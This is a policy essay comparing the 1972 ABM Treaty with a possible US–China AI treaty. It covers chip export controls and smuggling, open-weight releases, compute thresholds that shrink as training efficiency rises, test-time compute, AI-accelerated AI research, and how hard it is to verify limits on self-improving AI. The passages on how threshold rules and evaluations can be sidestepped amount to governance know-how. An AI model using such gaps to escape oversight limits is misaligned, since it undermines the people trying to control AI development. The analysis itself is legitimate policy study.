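People who favour a transfer ban can fairly reply that AI capability needs chips, which spread slowly. Nobody can download a chip, and few companies can make the best ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists the important suppliers, which are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China's chipmakers cannot get the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and struggle to produce the fast memory that AI chips need. In one forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

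The United States already has a hardware ban of this kind, which restricts the sale to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Smugglers get around the rules, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, American law did not prevent this, because it covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

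These leaks are large. Mahmood's opinion article *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) attributes most of China's computing power to smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. Distillation also weakens the controls, because a developer with fewer chips can make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of a rival's model (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026).

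Chinese models are still only months behind despite the controls. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes and argues that the Chinese laboratories would fall 12 to 24 months behind if Washington closed them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in this conclusion, but Moonshot's planning supports part of it. The company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American restrictions were already threatening delays when that story appeared in late November.

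A leak also does less lasting damage to a ban on chips than to a ban on software, because smuggled chips cannot be copied the way software can. A government that discovers a smuggling route can stop the next shipment, and the chips that already got through can do only a limited amount of work before they wear out or fall behind newer ones.

Chip controls do much less to limit capabilities that already exist. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but using a finished one may take very few. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. In October 2026 its researchers used GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, to turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Export controls could not prevent such attacks, which cost about $1,000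 each.

### Could a treaty between two states hold?

A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI seems unlikely to last if other developers are only three months behind. The two governments could stop at some level of capability, and a third country or a private company could soon catch up. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a follower could catch up before a signatory that had given notice was free to leave.

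But the closest followers are in China and the United States rather than in third countries. Of Raschka's two open-weight leaders, Moonshot is Chinese and Amazon is American, so a treaty between the two governments would cover both. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. Mahmood puts Russia as much as four years behind. The short delays in the table mostly show how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones, and how quickly both give their results away.

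Catching up is also easier than going ahead. Suppose the United States and China froze their best models at today's level and stopped releasing weights. A company in a third country could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best open-weight model, and start about three months behind the frozen models. It might close some of the gap by training on their outputs, but to pass them it would have to do its own research and large-scale training, with no stronger model to learn from. More efficient methods would make this cheaper every year, but the company would still need many chips. If suppliers refused to sell them and nobody rented them out, passing the frozen models would probably take years.

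That condition is hard to meet because the two governments do not control the whole supply chain. Its most important factories and machines come from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. In 1972 each superpower could keep its promise by controlling its own arms industry. An AI treaty would need the agreement of at least these other suppliers and the countries that host large data centres. That would still be a far smaller group than everyone who might want a powerful model.

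Private companies in the two countries are another difficulty. The governments of 1972 could stop building missile defences by cancelling their own orders. To stop AI development, today's governments would have to pass laws and enforce them against several competitors, each afraid of falling behind. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. CAISI observed in its report on an earlier Moonshot model that a growing number of Chinese companies were also reaching the frontier. A government would therefore have to watch all its leading developers, because one that broke the rules could soon be ahead. But it has powers over them that it lacks over foreign companies. A company that moved abroad to escape the rules would have to take its staff and find a large data centre in a country outside the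 agreement.

Whether two signatories are enough also depends on what the treaty is for. If Washington and Beijing mainly fear each other, a third country with a modest number of chips is a minor problem, much as fifty British interceptors would have been. If they fear that a criminal group will use AI to attack hospitals or banks, one copy of a model in that group's hands is enough. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) makes this point against the Cold War model. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, whereas developers around the world now send much of their work to Chinese models. A treaty between two states could limit criminal misuse by keeping the next generation of models from spreading, but it would do nothing about the weights already on people's computers.

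### What an AI version of Article IX could do

The ABM Treaty's ban on transfers is worth copying for AI, but the task would be harder. The 1972 ban protected a monopoly that two governments already had, while an AI ban could only slow the loss of a lead, and would slow it more for chips than for software.

The drafters could adapt both halves of Article IX. Instead of banning transfers, the parties could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to anyone outside the agreement. The ban on deployment abroad could become a requirement that their companies' overseas data centres follow the same rules as those at home. The parties would also have to ban renting out computing power for forbidden training runs, which the 1972 wording would not cover because the chips stay where they are. American export controls would be a poor political model. Article IX was a promise between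 two rivals about other countries, whereas the controls target one rival, China, which is unlikely to sign a treaty that makes them permanent. Some American policymakers would rather extend the US lead first and then negotiate from a stronger position.

A ban on releasing weights could work for models above an agreed level of capability, since a public release is easy to detect and the developer is easy to identify. Beijing would have to give up a policy that wins its companies users around the world, but it may be open to doing so, since it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The ban would have to be in force before a dangerous model was finished, because released weights can't be recalled. Interceptors shipped to an ally in violation of Article IX could have been returned, but a single developer's release makes a model available in every state,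 including those that signed the ban.

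## Limits on a technology that keeps improving

Chinese and American models both keep improving, so the lag between them is a few months. A limit written for today's models would soon apply to models its drafters had never seen. The negotiators of the 1972 ABM Treaty faced the same problem, though missile defense changed more slowly. The treaty had no end date, and before approving it, senators asked whether it covered lasers.

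### How the ABM Treaty handled new technology

Article VII allowed a government to install a faster interceptor or a better computer at its permitted site, as long as it kept to the treaty's other limits, such as the cap of 100 launchers. The Soviet Union rebuilt its Moscow system under this rule in the 1980s, adding new interceptors in underground silos and a large phased-array radar. The cap remained effective despite these improvements because each launcher could still attempt only about one interception during an attack.

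Article V covered improvements that the cap could not limit. It banned mobile and space-based systems whatever their performance, so the parties did not have to revise the ban as performance rose. It also banned developing and testing these systems. If it had banned only deployment, a government could have perfected an orbiting interceptor legally, left the treaty and launched hundreds.

The ban on development began at a stage the other side could observe. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the ban applied once field testing started on a prototype or "breadboard model", a rough working assembly of the parts. Laboratory work remained legal, which suited a treaty that each side checked by satellite.

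Article II defined ABM systems by their function and listed interceptors, launchers and radars only as what they "currently" consisted of, while Article III allowed the two sides to deploy only those three components. A laser that destroyed warheads would therefore be an ABM system under Article II, but Article III would not permit it. The State Department told the President in 1972 that the treaty would not allow either side to deploy such a system. The treaty did allow new devices that assisted an ABM system but could not replace an interceptor, launcher or radar.

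Agreed Statement D, one of the interpretations the delegations initialled, covered what would happen if someone invented a substitute for existing anti-ballistic missile technology. The two sides would discuss limits on systems "based on other physical principles" in the Standing Consultative Commission and adopt any limits by amending the treaty. On the usual reading, neither side could deploy the new system in the meantime. A government with a working laser defence would therefore have needed its rival's consent to deploy it, and a deadlock in the talks would have left the ban on deployment in place.

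### The dispute over space-based defences

In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its scientists hoped to destroy missiles with lasers and particle beams, including some based in orbit. Article V of the ABM Treaty appeared to ban testing any of these weapons in space.

The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), published by a conservative think tank that April, argued that it did not:

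1. Article II describes ABM systems as interceptors, launchers and radars, so "ABM system" in the treaty means the technology of 1972.
2. Article V bans space-based ABM systems only in that sense.
3. Agreed Statement D covers newer technology. It mentions systems "created in the future" and does not ban developing or testing them.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Heritage Foundation's reading |
|---|---|---|
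| Testing a laser defence in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Testing one at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying one | Banned unless both sides amended the treaty | Arguably allowed, subject to talks |

The first step is weak because it doesn't account for the functional definition or the word "currently". It also implies an odd treaty, which would have barred a country from defending its whole territory with the interceptors of 1972 but might have allowed it to do so with better technology. Smith said the only fair interpretation was that "any exotic system is banned".

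The Heritage Foundation's best evidence was Smith's own answer to Senator Margaret Chase Smith, who asked in 1972 about a laser defence. He said that the treaty prohibited deployment but not development work. But this answer also fits the narrow reading, because Article V did not prohibit developing a laser at a fixed site on land, and neither of them mentioned space.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration declared the broad reading legally correct, but said it would keep SDI within the narrow reading. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the negotiating record in 1987 and rejected the broad reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that would have violated the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The United States never tested a space-based laser against a strategic missile while the treaty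 was in force, as much because of Congress as because of the treaty's wording.

A test in June 1984 raised a harder question about what counted as a substitute. The United States hit a target with an interceptor that steered itself by an infrared sensor. Critics said that the sensor did the job of an ABM radar and was a banned mobile component because it flew on the interceptor. They also objected to the booster because it came from a Minuteman, an offensive missile, and Article VI barred giving such missiles an ABM capability. The Heritage Foundation replied that engineers had modified the booster so heavily that ordinary Minutemen gained no such capability, and that Agreed Statement D allowed the sensor. The treaty had no measurement that could settle whether the sensor replaced a radar or merely helped one.

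### The 1997 agreements on speed

In the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The ABM Treaty allowed such defences but did not define how they differed from strategic ones. After almost four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements in September 1997 that distinguished the two by speed.

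The agreements allowed defences with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second, provided their owners never tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had ranges over 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on targets applied to tests of faster interceptors, but each government had to judge for itself whether those systems were otherwise legal. The agreements also banned space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles.

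The limit on targets followed the same reasoning as the ban on testing "in an ABM mode". An intercontinental warhead travels at about 7 kilometres a second, so practice against targets moving at 5 kilometres a second would not prepare an army to stop one. But better sensors let the crew fire earlier and defend a larger area, even if the interceptor is no faster.

The agreements never took effect. Russia ratified them in 2000, but Bill Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, and the United States left the treaty two years later. The original bans were much more successful than this attempt to add new numerical limits, since neither side deployed a banned type of ABM system in thirty years. But the bans also contributed to the treaty's end, because they prevented tests that George W. Bush wanted.

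### How quickly a compute threshold loses its meaning

A treaty on AI would have far less time to adjust. Its most likely limit is a compute threshold, and algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, is rising quickly. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. If so, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is:

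C(t) = C(0) / 6^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column shows how many H100 chips, each busy 40 per cent of the time, would be needed to finish the run in thirty days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 49,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 230 |

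The first run needs a substantial data centre, but the last would need about thirty servers, which fit in an ordinary room. If the treaty's threshold were still 10^26 after three years, a developer could reach the original capability with less than half a per cent of the permitted computing. The 1997 talks took almost four years, and at this rate the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1,300 in that time.

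The calculation assumes that the past rate continues, that whoever is evading the limit knows the new methods, and that those methods improve efficiency as much in small runs as in large ones. The last assumption is doubtful. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in one of 10^25. If many real improvements are like this, the efficiency of the small runs at the bottom of the table would grow less than sixfold a year.

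A treaty that held training compute constant could also slow the measured gains in training efficiency. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations and the next year's model with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had been held to 10^25 both times, they might have seemed only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their compute doesn't grow much in that time.

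A lower rate would only delay the problem. In an older forecast, CNAS projected that cheaper hardware and better methods together would cut the cost of training to a given level about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Even at that rate, computing needs would fall 64-fold in three years.

Existing laws rely on fixed thresholds. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that outside analysts put only a few models above California's threshold, and expected other leading laboratories to cross it soon. It also warned that better methods could produce riskier models below the threshold. DeepSeek's models were below it, though American government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

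### Kaplan's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan gave the first good evidence of how much computation a leading developer used to train its models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that the figures include reinforcement learning.

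A treaty that made developers declare every training run above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. Efficiency gains are only part of the reason, because a threshold based on outsiders' inflated estimates of Anthropic's computing would have been too high from the first day. The negotiators of 1972 could see each other's launchers before they chose a number, but a government that wants to set a compute threshold first needs honest figures from its own companies and its rival's.

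backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make developers publish their training methods, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication would help secret projects. Another user concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers thought.

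In reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. If he is right, training a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations today, and the threshold would be just low enough to cover the strongest models. But if efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a developer could match Fable 5 with half that much computing less than five months later.

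### Gains without a large new training run

A threshold also misses improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to get from GPT-4o to the much more capable o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

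Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. Progress may have been slower in fields without such checks.

A threshold could also count the computing used in reinforcement learning, but the drafters would have to decide how to treat existing models. A developer could download open weights, whose pretraining someone else had paid for, and improve them with a run far below the limit. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to address this by also covering models made by further training a covered model, if the extra training exceeded a separate threshold and cost more than $10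 million. A treaty could instead count all the operations used to train a model and the models it was built from, but it would then need a reliable record of that training.

Users can also get more from a finished model by giving it more computing power while it works, which is called test-time compute. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep a solution that passes a check. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, and fifty have a 92 per cent chance. None of this requires further training or changes the model's weights.

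*More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI testing institute, AISI, reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computing power, and that this limit also affects how fast the most advanced AI appears to improve. A government with a large data centre could therefore get more out of a permitted model than an inspector with little computing power would see. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by banning launchers that could be reloaded rapidly. An AI treaty could hardly ban repeated attempts at a problem, so only a limit on chips would cap the number of attempts.

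### AI's part in AI research

AI models now do some of the work of improving AI, whereas interceptors never helped to design better interceptors. If the models speed up that work, the annual gain in efficiency could rise above sixfold.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The team also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration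 from continuing over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes other laboratories' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, and AI may help less with messier work.

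*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains Anthropic's own test for this kind of acceleration. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at which significant help from AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two used to. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

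Researchers disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's public findings to show that it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had done so by 15 July. METR used figures from a private version of the Risk Report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, just below 2. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

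*My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower estimate, that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, researchers also need computing for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. METR's range includes this lower estimate. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8 when the total factor is 2, but by only 1.08 when the total is 1.1.

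The difference matters a great deal for a threshold. If all the acceleration came from better efficiency, a sixfold annual gain would become about 8.6-fold at 1.2 times the old pace and 36-fold at twice the old pace. At twice the pace, the computing needed for a given capability would fall as far in one year as the table shows for two.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

One remedy is to write a falling threshold into the treaty. It could start at 10^26 operations and fall sixfold every year, so that it tracked capability instead of the amount of computing. The two sides would have to agree only once, which would avoid a repeat of the 1997 talks.

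But they would have to guess the rate. If efficiency actually improved threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too strict after three years. If it improved tenfold, a rate Davidson has heard rumoured, the threshold would be almost five times too loose. A technical body could correct the schedule, but legislators have been reluctant to hand over that power even within one American state, and the United States and China would trust a common regulator even less. In California, SB 1047 would have let a state agency set thresholds. The sponsors of SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions by regulation, in a package of changes that a California Assembly analysis attributes to opponents' concerns. SB 53 instead requires the state's technology department to report annually, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need to change.

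A falling threshold would also cover more people over time. Even with a fixed threshold, the number of models covered would grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, has attacked a draft American bill that uses the 10^25 threshold, saying that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks has a point about the number of companies, but raising the threshold to exempt them would also exempt models with dangerous capabilities.

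The number of people a treaty covers is mainly a problem for verification. Evaluators could plausibly work inside ten large companies, but not inside every university and start-up with 230 chips, and satellites would not help find them. A schedule that lowered the threshold at the sixfold rate might keep it useful for a year or two, before the runs it covered became too small to monitor.

### Limiting research

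Another approach is to slow the improvement itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would similarly give the state authority to cap the development and use of AI that can design its successor without human input.

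The ABM Treaty's ban began at field testing, but AI research has no such visible stage. Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement. Programmers at AI companies already use AI all day. Companies could also easily satisfy a rule against models acting "without human input" by having someone approve each step.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it would be to verify a limit on acceleration. Anthropic agreed to cooperate and gave METR's team unusual access, but the team still could not narrow its estimate of the acceleration to better than a factor of two. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. A Chinese inspector would ask for the same evidence.

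Large experiments are the nearest thing AI has to a field test. If many new methods work well only at large scale, as Davidson discusses, researchers have to try them at that scale to find out which are worth using. A limit on the total computing available for research would allow fewer of these trials. This would slow the discovery of methods that work well only in large runs, though people could still come up with ideas and test them on a few hundred chips. Governments could check compliance through chip inventories and records of chip use, though both involve problems of access.

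### Defining the limit by function

Drafters could also copy Article II and define the limit by what a model can do. A rule against models that can take over a power grid would apply whether the developer used 10^26 operations or 10^23 to train the model, so improvements in training would not weaken it.

It is difficult to find out whether a model has the forbidden ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Results also depend on test-time compute, so a treaty would have to specify how much testers could use. A $1,000 evaluation might clear a model that a government could make dangerous by spending $1 million.

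The answer may also arrive late. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in a filing on 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added in a filing on 2 November that this had already occurred. To deal with the delay, the company's policy counts acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. That is sensible for a company judging itself, but rivals would each have to trust the other's forecast of its own secret research, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts out of METR's public report.

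Functional limits are more practical for narrow abilities than for broad ones such as speeding up research. Testers can give a model a specific task, like breaking into a replica of a military control system, and see whether it succeeds. The result would still be only a lower bound on the model's ability, since a model that fails might succeed with more time or better tools.

### Which kind of limit lasts longer

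The ABM Treaty's qualitative bans lasted because they did not depend on how good the technology was. The treaty still banned space-based interceptors in 2001, as it had in 1972, and Agreed Statement D kept new inventions out of service until both sides consented. Under a compute limit, however, a better training method is legal until the parties agree to lower the threshold, and the side that is ahead gains from every month of delay. An AI treaty should copy the default in Agreed Statement D by forbidding the use of any model that shows a dangerous ability on an agreed test, regardless of how its developer trained it, until both governments accept the safeguards.

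Copying the ABM Treaty's default ban on deployment would give less protection with AI than it did with missile defences in 1972. A government that had invented a laser defence would still have needed years of visible construction to deploy it, whereas a developer can put a finished AI model to work the same day, unseen. A ban on use alone would therefore come too late. The parties would also have to restrict training, as Article V restricted development, and they would need evaluators inside the laboratories to do it.

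A compute threshold can still help decide where those evaluators should look. At 10^26 it would already miss most of Anthropic's recent models, so the parties would have to start lower, using figures the companies disclosed, and reduce it every year. Even then, it would probably guide inspectors for only a few years. A threshold fixed as a permanent limit on what AI can do would be obsolete before a treaty like the 1972 one finished its first five-year review.

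## What each side gave up by accepting limits

Even a well-drafted limit lasts only while both governments want to keep it. A government that badly wants a weapon will not give it up just because satellites can count it. The usual argument about the ABM Treaty is based on the hardware's properties and largely leaves out what the governments wanted. The rival explanation is that missile defences were expensive, might not have worked and were easy to overwhelm, so neither side lost much by limiting them.

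### The short life of Safeguard

Safeguard, the American system at Grand Forks, cost about $6 billion, unadjusted for inflation. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. In February 1976 the Army switched off the radar that guided the interceptors.

Opponents in Congress pointed out that the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each of its missiles. Thirteen missiles with eight warheads each carry 104 warheads, which is more than the number of interceptors at the site. The Soviet Union had well over a thousand missiles.

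Safeguard's closure is imperfect evidence that missile defences were worthless, because the treaty had already cut the system to a single site, which was never going to protect much. But doubts about the system's value predated the treaty. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

### Maurer's account of who wanted the treaty

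That vote is an important part of the history in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018). Maurer argues that people support arms control for different reasons, depending on what they think causes war, and that the ABM Treaty lasted because it gave each group something it wanted.

| Aim | Supposed cause of war | What the ABM Treaty offered |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms industries and the attitudes they promote | From the 1980s, a basis for deep cuts in nuclear missiles |
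| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | A permanent limit on a dangerous technology |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | A brake on Soviet defences while American research continued |

Lyndon Johnson, who first proposed limits, wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences while he was fighting in Vietnam and paying for large social programmes. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone.

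Richard Nixon's government was divided over missile defence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a Safeguard system of a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, wanted to stop ABM construction altogether.

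After the close vote in the Senate, Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites soon. If the United States could build only two, they preferred to limit the Soviet Union to two as well. They therefore began to promote strict limits on a weapon they believed in, alongside colleagues who thought it was dangerous. The American proposals of April 1970 came out of this alliance.

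Laird and Packard reconsidered when Congress seemed willing to fund more sites to protect missile fields. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed that the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow system. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

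The treaty still gave those seeking an advantage much of what they wanted. It allowed research, testing at agreed ranges and one working base, and it had a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegation considered unnecessary. Supporters of a complete ban had argued that it would be easier to verify because any test would be a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of undetected Soviet cheating so that American engineers could keep testing. The two governments chose the less verifiable of the two treaties on offer, which is evidence against the view that easy verification made the deal attractive.

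Maurer's account mostly explains American behaviour. Few Soviet documents are available, and Maurer describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed. Soviet leaders may have shared the worry about instability or just feared American computers.

### Why the United States left

The treaty ended in 2002, although launchers and big radars were as easy to count as they had been thirty years earlier and reconnaissance satellites had improved. This suggests that the hardware's properties were not what had held it together.

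Missile defence had become more valuable to the United States. Even a small system might stop a handful of missiles from a minor enemy, and North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. American technology had also improved enough for serious testing. Washington now wanted the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty to permit more deployments, but Russia refused, and George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

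Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural end of the original bargain. Supporters who wanted a lasting limit had had one for thirty years. Those who wanted an advantage had stalled the Soviet programme, continued research and waited for a better time to build. Once this second group stopped supporting the treaty, too few people in Washington were left to defend it.

The withdrawal is strong evidence that visible hardware alone cannot preserve a treaty. Visibility still matters, because a country under constant observation has more reason to leave openly and with the required notice, as the United States did, than to cheat.

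### What restraint on AI would cost

A slowdown in AI could delay medicines and lose companies civilian customers. The limit on missile defences delayed no medicines, and hardly any company lost a civilian customer because of it. Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, also believes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His plan would let companies go on training models, but at a pace that gave them time to make each one safe. Even so, a treaty that delayed a cure by a year would harm the people who needed it during that year.

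Governments may also fear losing a lasting strategic lead. Some people expect AI to reach superintelligence, meaning it would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes their argument that superintelligence could give one country a decisive military advantage, which would make a race inevitable and cooperation naive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that in 2024 a congressional commission on China advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI with general human abilities. Both papers oppose such a race.

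Nobody knows how large this advantage would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who warn of a Chinese "lead in AI" seldom say what the lead would consist of. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, engineers and assembly lines, however well a model performs on tests. If Bauschard is right, a country that accepted limits would give up less than the advocates of a race suppose. But a government has to act on its own estimate, and it may not be willing to risk its security by assuming that the advantage is small.

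Fear of a decisive lead also makes the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a breakthrough, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

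Domestic opposition may reduce what the United States gives up by accepting limits, as it did in 1969. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres. Local opponents blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If American companies eventually could not build what they wanted, people who care mainly about beating China might start to favour a cap on both countries, for the same reason Laird did, though that point is still some way off.

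### Equal limits for unequal parties

Equal limits were easy to arrange for missile defences because each country had, or was building, only a small system. They were harder to arrange for offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement of 1972 let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, and Congress responded by asking that any future treaty set equal levels for the two sides.

China is far behind the United States in computing. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* put a year's output of Huawei's newest AI chips at less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity produced by its American competitors. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so how equal the two countries look depends on whether one compares their computing or their models.

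Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20. A freeze would make the American lead permanent. Halving both totals would leave 50 and 10, the same ratio. An equal cap of 50 would require the United States to switch off half its chips while letting China more than double its own. Beijing would probably reject the first two options, and Washington the third.

Unequal limits are possible if the weaker side gets something else. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer points out that this gave Japan a considerable advantage close to home. China might similarly accept a lower cap on chips in return for an end to export controls, or for access to American models. But the precedent is not very encouraging, since Japan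 renounced the treaty in 1934.

### The case against any deal

Dodge and Hochberg think that even a treaty with equal terms would be unequal in practice. American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, whereas in China the Communist Party stands above the law and could let Chinese companies ignore it. The country that is behind also gains most if everyone promises to slow down and it secretly carries on. A country that keeps its promise may understand a banned weapon less well than one that cheats, because it has stopped working on the weapon.

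Dodge and Hochberg take their historical evidence from the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German armed forces after the First World War. The other signatories knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg would rely instead on the American advantage in chips, which has a half-life of five to ten years by the estimates they cite. They also want allies to enforce export controls much more strictly.

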